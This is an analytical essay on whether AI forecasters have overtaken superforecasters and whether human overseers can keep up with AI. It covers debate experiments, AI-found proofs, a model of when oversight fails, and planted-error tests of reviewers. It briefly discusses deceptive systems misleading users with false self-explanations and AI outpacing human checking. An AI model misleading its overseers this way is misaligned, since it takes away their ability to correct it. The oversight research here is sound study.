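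Good Judgment's evidence that superforecasters are still better than AI is thin. The company describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did, and says superforecasters consistently beat the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but on the Brier score a correct forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.006. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so a few such wins prove little. Good Judgment also says AI models haven't matched superforecasters in its client work, but admits that the sample is small.

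### Are the AI systems just copying the market?

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, and some AI models just repeat it. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complained in July that nobody had checked whether the new leaders were also repeating the market price.

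Dominus checked a month later. The Institute runs its own AI models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. Their typical index on market questions was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher, 70.9, by submitting the price unchanged.

Cassi's 76.6 is well above that. Even copying the price from the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the one in the question, would have scored only 72.3, so Cassi's system does more than copy the price it is given. But it does use the price. When an earlier version disagreed strongly with the market, another AI model reviewed the forecast, which improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. A system with web access could also beat the original price without much judgement of its own, by looking up the same event on a larger and more accurate market.

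The superforecasters saw the prices too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The copying objection is right about GPT-4.5, but it does little to explain why people lost to Cassi. To compare independent judgement, the Institute would have to hide the price from both the people and the AI systems, and stop the AI systems from searching for it.

### Metaculus tests people again each season

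Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that avoid the frozen baseline. It fields ten professional forecasters, called Pros, chosen for their record on the site. *FutureEval Spring Results* covers January to April 2026, when the Pros and the AI systems, or bots, answered the same 99 questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

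Metaculus combined the ten Pros' forecasts into one and did the same for a team of ten bots. It picked the bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so a bot couldn't join the team through a lucky run on the questions that counted. If the event happens, the bot team's score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

If the bots said 70% and the Pros 80%, the bots score −13.4. Zero means the teams did equally well.

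| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The latest figure, for summer, comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Its interval in the table was calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson gives. The Pros are still ahead, but by far less than chance could produce. They do better as individuals, though only four beat every bot in the summer, down from nine of the ten in the spring.

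Anyone who had extended the trend from the first four seasons would have predicted no crossover, because the bots were, if anything, falling further behind. They then made up almost the whole gap before Metaculus next tested them against Pros. In July 2026 Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human baseline up to date, and cited its statement that the Pros had won every competition "by a large margin". By then the spring tournament had ended, and the Pros no longer had a large lead.

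This design addresses several of Good Judgment's complaints. It uses current forecasters, lets them discuss the questions, and doesn't need a statistical link between years. However, the questions are still mostly short-term, and about a hundred of them are too few to detect a small difference.

Results from Metaculus's open tournaments support the same conclusion. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

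### Have superforecasters improved since 2024?

The obvious way to find out would have been the new round with superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute planned for the fall of 2026. In October Harford wrote that more human forecasts were on the way. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July statement as the evidence of parity after talking to people at the Institute, so the new round had evidently produced no published result by then.

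No other direct evidence shows that superforecasters have improved. They may not have improved much without AI help, because unlike a Go player with an engine, a forecaster waits weeks or months for an outcome, and the outcome doesn't reveal what the right probability was. A 70% forecast may have been excellent even if the event didn't happen.

Human forecasters may well have improved with AI help since the baseline was measured. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger listed this among the things that could delay AI's parity with top forecasters.

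The Metaculus results suggest that the best human forecasters have not improved greatly since 2024. If they had, AI systems that match the frozen baseline should be losing clearly to live human opponents, but they are nearly level with both. The comparison is loose, because Pros and superforecasters are different groups answering different questions, but it gives no sign that AI systems appear level with humans only because the baseline was frozen.

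A new round will be better at showing who is ahead now than whether people have changed. The superforecasters' 2024 market score has a standard error of about 0.0086, based on the interval that Dominus gives. Answering more questions next time won't reduce that uncertainty, so their score would have to change by more than about 0.017 for the change to be statistically significant. That threshold is as large as their entire advantage over the market in 2024. If all 90 market questions from the 2024 round eventually resolve, it will fall only to about 0.013.

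Researchers could instead measure human progress against an old AI model. Metaculus still runs a bot on OpenAI's o3, with nearly the same instructions as in 2025. If the Pros' lead over that bot has grown, either the Pros have improved or the bot has become worse because its knowledge is out of date. A news search makes up for some of the outdated knowledge, but probably not all, so this method would tend to exaggerate human progress.

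### When human judges become stricter

Some tests have no human score to beat because people act as the judges, but the judges' standards can still change. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. A November 2026 study found that voters judged unchanged models more harshly over time. This may be because people had got used to better chatbots and expected more.

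Suppose judges approved of 70% of a chatbot's answers in 2024 but would approve of only 60% of them today. A new chatbot with 68% approval today would look slightly worse than the old one, although today's judges would rate it eight points higher. The researchers corrected for this change in judges' standards by comparing each model with reference models that people had judged in the same period.

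The same error can affect a frozen human baseline whenever people do the marking. If examiners graded human essays in 2024 and grade AI essays more strictly in 2026, AI will seem to overtake humans later than it really did. The organisers can avoid this without collecting new human essays if they save the old ones and mix them, unlabelled, into the 2026 batch.

### How to keep a human baseline current

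Wei and co-authors (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations and drew up a checklist for designing and reporting them. Following the checklist would prevent many of the faults in one-off tests. A baseline that researchers want to use for years needs a few more steps.

The first is to define the people by a rule that someone else can apply later, which the label "superforecasters" doesn't provide. The rule should cover practice, time and tools, as well as what record qualifies a person, how many people answer each question and whether they can talk to each other. The two hours of practice behind the old Atari baseline would have attracted attention sooner if every later comparison had mentioned them.

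The most useful change to ForecastBench would be to randomly assign half the superforecasters to work alone, as in 2024, and half to work in teams that could update their forecasts. Both groups would answer the same questions as current AI systems. The difference between the groups would show how much the 2024 format held people back, which repeating that format can't show. Good Judgment has proposed its own competition, with continuous updating, several question formats, topics chosen by decision-makers, and public results. That would be a better test of the kind of forecasting its clients use, provided that someone without a stake in the result ran it.

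Repeated tests should include some of the same people and some new ones. If the average rises only because weaker members have left the profession, the people who took both tests will show no improvement. In most fields, unaided baselines probably need repeating only every few years, but assisted ones need repeating much more often.

The rounds also need some items in common. The invented example of the plant pathologists assumed that the 2027 photographs were as hard as the 2024 ones, but real organisers would have to check. They could keep 40 of the old photographs secret and reuse them alongside 60 new ones. Suppose the pathologists averaged 72% on the old photographs in 2024 and 80% in 2027, but only 76% on the new ones. The pathologists have improved by eight points, and the new photographs are four points harder. An AI system tested on the new photographs should be compared with the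 76%.

That eight-point gain needs an error margin. If individual pathologists' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a different group of fifty takes each test, the 95% interval is about 4 to 12 points. With groups of ten, it would be about −1 to 17, and the organisers couldn't tell whether anyone had improved.

Retesting forecasters requires new questions, because the outcomes of the old ones are known. The new questions can follow the same template, such as whether a particular price will rise over the next month. Their difficulty will still vary from month to month, so it is safer to give people and AI the same questions at the same time.

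Secret AI use is a bigger problem when a test is repeated. Suppose a chatbot raises scores from 60% to 80%. If nobody uses one in the first round and a quarter of the "unaided" group does in the second, the average rises five points and looks like human learning. Shen and Tamkin found in their pilots that warnings alone don't prevent secret use. For tasks that take hours, the organisers can supervise people or record their screens. They can also run common AI models on the same questions and look for human answers that match the models' answers suspiciously well, just as the Institute detected that GPT-4.5 was copying prices.

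Organisers can't watch a forecaster for three days, but they could supervise a random subgroup for a few hours and compare its results with those of unsupervised people who had the same time limit. Otherwise they should allow AI openly and record which systems people used. In its account of the spring tournament, Metaculus doesn't mention whether the Pros were allowed AI. If they used it heavily, the bots nearly matched people who already had AI help, which is a stronger result for AI than nearly matching unaided people.

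For this reason, organisers should publish unaided and assisted scores separately, each with its date and interval. They should also decide in advance how small a difference counts as parity, because otherwise a test with too few questions will always seem to show parity. With a limit of five points either way on the Metaculus scale, the spring result would qualify, since its whole interval, from −4.9 to 2.4, falls within the limit. The summer result would not, although its average was closer to zero.

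## Can people who oversee AI keep up by learning from it?

People can learn from an AI system that is better than they are, but at the current speed of AI progress this probably extends their ability to oversee it by only a few months. Overseers get more help from the fact that checking work is often easier than producing it, and from tools that can do part of the checking. In the autumn of 2026, experts understood and improved some proofs that AI had found, and accepted others because a computer had verified them. In experiments with ordinary people, AI debates made participants somewhat better at judging the claims under debate, but there was little sign that they became better at judging on their own.

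### Doing the work and judging it

*Oversight capacity* is how well people can judge, correct or stop an AI system's work, using whatever tools they have. Doing a task, judging someone else's work on it unaided, and judging that work with tools are abilities that can improve or decline separately.

A piece of algebra shows the difference. In 1981 the mathematician Arnold Schönhage published a roundabout way of calculating sums such as *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, give a small version. Let *p*₃ = 0 and *q*₃ = −*q*₁ − *q*₂. Then, whatever numbers the *x*'s and *y*'s are, the sum equals

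the total over *j* = 1, 2, 3 of [(*x*₁ + *p*ⱼ)(*y*ⱼ + *q*ⱼ) + (*x*₂ − *p*ⱼ)*y*ⱼ], minus (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃).

Few people would think of replacing two multiplications with seven, which saves work in large calculations because many sums can share the first six products. But anyone who remembers school algebra can multiply out the brackets and confirm that the extra terms cancel. For example, with *p* = 2, 3 and *q* = 4, 5, and every *x* and *y* equal to 1, the three brackets come to 14, 22 and −7. Adding these and subtracting 6 gives 23, which is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5. A person could check a formula a thousand times longer with a computer algebra program.

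So AI can become better than people at doing a task while they are still able to oversee it. Oversight fails when people can no longer tell good work from bad, even with tools, and that may happen much later.

In some fields, judging work takes nearly as much skill as doing it. A person needs to be almost as skilled as a good forecaster to judge whether 30% is a sensible probability for a coup next year. Checking software is sometimes easier. A test can expose a program that crashes, but a reviewer who couldn't have written the program may not recognise a well-hidden security hole. Correcting work also usually takes more skill than rejecting it.

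### The case for learning from the system

The hopeful argument is that people can learn more from a more capable AI system, so supervisors who keep learning from it will get better at overseeing it as it improves.

AlphaGo's most famous move is some evidence that overseers can keep up by learning from AI. In its second game against Lee Sedol, the program played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Go students are taught to play that move only on the third or fourth line, and some players thought the program's operator had made a mistake. DeepMind's David Silver tells the story in an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), and says the move is "part of Go knowledge now". Experts who had mistaken a strong move for a blunder later learned to judge such moves better.

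Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose that AI systems teach in this way on purpose (*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, 2025). Interpretability is the study of why an AI system behaves as it does. Most of its methods examine the system from outside or look at its internal workings. In *agentic interpretability*, the system helps its user understand it over a long conversation. It keeps track of what the user knows and finds confusing, and offers explanations the user may not know to ask for. Kim and colleagues imagine a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. A conversational version of AlphaZero could build puzzles around that weakness, answer questions and adjust to the player's mistakes, whereas the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts saw only a fixed set of puzzles.

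Kim and colleagues also propose a way to measure what the person has learned. After the conversation, the person predicts how the system will behave in new cases, such as which of several answers it will rate as good, and researchers compare the predictions with what it does. A person who predicts accurately without help has learned something about the system. But Kim and colleagues report no experiment showing that people learn more from these conversations than from ordinary study.

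The method also depends on the system's cooperation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive system could mislead its user, and say that inspecting a system's internals may suit high-stakes uses better. They suggest combining the two by questioning a system while researchers alter parts of its network, which would make a false explanation more likely to conflict with what the researchers can see.

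Even a cooperative system may not be able to explain why it behaves as it does. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation need not reflect the computation that produced an answer, and that a system may add errors or pass on biases when it explains itself. The user could then form a clear but false picture of the system. The prediction test offers some protection because a false picture should lead to wrong predictions, but only if the new cases include situations where the picture is wrong.

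### Do AI advice and debate improve human judges?

In an AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who is right. Researchers hope that a false claim will be hard to defend against an equally capable opponent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 507 people recruited online. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. About half had started with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

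In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a group that questioned a single AI adviser instead, it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate result overstates the benefit because the group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so some people could have improved just by guessing again. But two other groups also read debates, before discussing them with other people or with AI models, and they started at about 50%. The percentages imply that the three groups had 324 members in total, and that their accuracy rose from 48% to 59% after reading. So debate probably helps, but these non-experts were still wrong about two times in five. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 got about 85% right on the same kind of question without reading any debate.

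The single adviser had to defend whichever statement it was given, so it was wrong half the time by design. This is a reasonable imitation of an untrustworthy system, but most current systems are right far more often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested a more typical adviser in two studies. People who had extra help designed to improve their oversight did no better overall than people who simply consulted an accurate AI model. Debate may therefore be most useful when the adviser is unreliable. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. A single AI consultant lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% among people with mainstream beliefs.

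These results all concern judging with tools. Carro and colleagues came closest to testing what people could do afterwards. They gave one group a debate about one statement, then asked about a different statement on the same subject. 58.4% answered correctly (95% interval 49% to 67%), compared with 57.6% of people asked about the statement they had seen debated. Carro and colleagues conclude from this similarity that the benefit transfers. But the interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, and 58.4% is statistically compatible with guessing, so the data are consistent with both full transfer and none. The question also came straight after the debate, when people could still remember the arguments. A better test would be to have people judge new claims alone a few weeks later.

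### What mathematicians learned in the autumn of 2026

Experts may learn much more than people recruited online, and the AI-found proofs of autumn 2026 are a test of this. The best-documented case concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. Finding the shortest routes between every pair of *n* places, a problem known as APSP, takes about *n*³. Decades of work had brought only tiny improvements, and researchers had built a whole theory on the assumption that neither exponent could be lowered. On 5 October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. On a list of a million numbers, the new exponent alone would save about 1% of the steps, and the algorithm has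 enormous hidden overhead, so the result matters for theory and not for practical computing.

An internal Anthropic model had found the central algorithm without human input while it was supposed to be working on a cryptography problem. Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September, at most about five weeks before they published. In that time they simplified it, replaced some of the model's argument with known results, and turned it into a data structure that can answer one query at a time. They also worked out its consequences for dozens of other problems. This work takes much more understanding than confirming that each step is correct.

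They were also about as well prepared as anyone could be, because they had already tried similar approaches using other identities, without success. The model succeeded by building on Schönhage's identity. They could judge the central idea themselves, although they used Claude to help check details. After they finished writing, an Anthropic model verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They left out some slightly faster algorithms because these were much more complicated, which suggests that a version people can follow may be a little worse than the best one available.

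Karingula and Lovett published a simpler proof, with weaker exponents, nine days later, so the idea quickly spread beyond the two people who saw it first. But Karingula and Lovett had a large group of AI agents search for simplifications, then refined the proof with ChatGPT and Codex. This is good evidence that experts can learn fast with AI, though weak evidence about what they could do alone.

A similar case concerns the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had been stuck just short of this for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three as saying that the main ideas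 were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. In the quotation, they don't say how long this took or how much they could now do with the ideas on their own. Other researchers cited the result within days, in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which shows that news of it had spread but not that anyone had learned the argument.

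Experts had a much harder time with OpenAI's release of 6 October. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that people had understood almost none of the 372 major results he counted in it. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of finding approximate solutions to hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked towards a proof for years, but found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked Astra what one key component was for, and it pieced together an answer from claims scattered through the paper. Lean had already certified the proof, so she knew the theorem was true, but she depended on Astra to understand why. Even so, she thought people had a lot to learn from the proof.

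The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, shows that a proof can be verified well before people understand it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. At five seconds a line, one person would need about twelve working years to read it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November. Reading that version at the same speed would take about 106 hours, though five seconds is rarely enough to understand a line.

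Mathematicians could accept the theorem before they understood the proof because they only had to trust that the checking program works correctly and that the formal statement at the end of the proof expresses the Riemann hypothesis. That statement is short enough for experts to read themselves.

Few other kinds of oversight have such a tool. Lean can check only claims that people can state exactly, and nobody can state "this treatment plan is good for the patient" that way. Even in mathematics, people's understanding is falling behind the proofs. Aaronson (2026) wrote on 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, that the Riemann proof "already feels like last week's news". He and his dinner guests were still trying to take in another major proof when the next one arrived during the meal. Earlier that month, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, he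 said results were coming too fast for him to write about each one, but he made an exception for a conjecture named partly after him.

### Inherited errors and ordinary checkers

Overseers who learn from the system they oversee may pick up its mistakes. Someone who learned Go entirely from an engine, for example, might share its blind spot for large rings of stones and so be unable to catch that error.

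A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a system makes a serious error in 10% of its work, and an overseer who learned the subject independently misses a fifth of those errors. Then 2% of the work contains an error that nobody catches. Now suppose that lessons from the system halve the overseer's ordinary misses, to a tenth, but that the overseer also takes over a quarter of the system's blind spots and never notices those errors. The undetected share becomes

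10% × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 3.25%.

The overseer has learned a lot but now does a worse job. With these numbers, the lessons help only if the overseer inherits fewer than one in nine of the system's errors. The real fraction is unknown and probably varies a lot between subjects. Overseers could lower it by learning from several sources, including systems from different developers, older textbooks and each other. But different AI systems may make the same errors if they were trained on much the same data.

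Relying on AI could also erode the skills people need to check its work. The evidence on deskilling is mixed, and the studies of doctors suggest that a large permanent loss is unlikely. But those doctors were looking for growths themselves, and a reviewer who mostly approves work that an AI has already checked may get less practice.

The mathematical cases also involve people with unusual expertise. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had spent years on closely related problems, and Moshkovitz had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career. Most people who check AI output at work are not leading experts and have little time for each item. They also may not use a teaching tool even when it's free, as the Lichess players showed.

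Experts can reduce this problem by teaching others what they have learned. Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote the central part of their paper for non-experts, without the subject's usual specialist language. Ordinary checkers can also pool their judgements. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to confident people, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. That is better than the 59% for individuals, but still poor for supervising important work.

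### How many months does learning buy?

The most serious objection is that an AI developer can release a much better system before people have learned what they can from the last one. The earlier crossover formula also gives the time left before oversight fails. It divides the gap by the machine's rate of progress minus the human rate, where the gap is now how much further AI can pull ahead of its overseers before oversight fails.

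METR's time horizon is a convenient unit. Suppose an AI system's horizon today equals the longest task that people can check reliably, and that oversight breaks down once the horizon is eight times as long as the longest task they can check. The eightfold limit is invented, but the calculation works the same way with any other limit. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, its recent rate, and people learn nothing, it would reach the limit after three doublings, or 10.8 months. The table shows how learning changes that, and repeats the calculation for the slower rate that METR measured in March 2025.

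| Length of task that people can check | Oversight fails after, if AI doubles every 3.6 months | Oversight fails after, if AI doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% a year | 10.3 months | 19.3 months |
| Stays the same | 10.8 months | 21 months |
| Grows by 10% a year | 11.3 months | 22.8 months |
| Doubles every year | 15.4 months | 50.4 months |
| Doubles every six months | 27 months | never |

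At AI's current rate of improvement, people who get 10% better at checking it each year gain two weeks. If they doubled their checking ability every year, which would be extraordinary without better tools, they would gain less than five months. That same doubling would gain them almost two and a half years if AI improved at the slower rate.

As in the earlier model, people might learn faster as the system pulls further ahead. Each year, Go professionals closed about a quarter of the gap between their opening play and the engine's. At that rate, overseers would reach the limit after 12.2 months, a gain of about six weeks. To stay below the limit permanently, they would have to learn fast enough to halve the gap every seven and a half months if AI stopped improving. At the Go professionals' rate, halving it would take nearly three years. The comparison is rough, because chances of winning a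 Go game and lengths of software tasks are very different measures, but the shortfall is large.

Unlike learning, better tools can raise the limit on the length of tasks people can check in a single step. A tool that lets people check tasks four times as long adds two doublings, or 7.2 months at the current rate. For proofs in Lean, the limit on length has almost disappeared. An organisation that has to choose between training its reviewers and giving them better tools should probably put the tools first. It would still need trained people to decide what the tool should check and notice when it has checked the wrong thing.

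### Testing oversight with planted errors

An organisation can test whether its overseers are keeping up by inserting known errors into the work they review and counting how many they find. Suppose a company has 20 engineers who review code written by AI. Every few months, it could mix faulty code into their normal work and randomly assign each item to be reviewed with or without AI help. It should also include sound code, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

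To have an 80% chance of picking up a fall in the detection rate from 70% to 60%, the organisers need about 350 planted errors per round in each condition, or about 18 per engineer. In practice they would need somewhat more, because results from the same engineer tend to be similar. They should take errors from real failures where they can, since invented ones may be too easy, and remove all planted errors before the code goes into use. They should also keep some errors secret, as with the plant pathologists' photographs, and reuse them in later rounds with engineers who haven't seen them.

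Some planted errors should be ones that the AI assistant misses when it reviews the code alone, so that the company can measure inherited errors. The company could give a randomly chosen half of the engineers regular lessons from the AI, then compare which planted errors each half finds unaided. If the taught engineers find more of the errors that the assistant catches than the others do, but fewer of those it misses, they have learned its blind spots along with its skills.

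The organisers also have to decide which work people see. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which human raters checked facts only where an AI model's confidence was 75% or lower. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, received different kinds of AI help, which is a good way to compare them. Sending people only the doubtful cases saves time, but then nobody looks for errors the system makes confidently. Organisers should therefore plant some errors among the confident cases and have people review a random sample of those cases.

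At least some of the time, reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the AI's. This gives them practice and measures their unaided performance without a separate test. If AI help doubles the speed of reviewing, working without it one day in ten reduces output by only 5%. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that practice alone may not be enough, so reviewers should also find out which errors they missed and why.

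If the organisers also record how long each task would take a skilled person, they can see at what task length detection starts to fail. The company could then replace the invented eightfold limit with a measured one and avoid giving its AI tasks too long for its reviewers to check.
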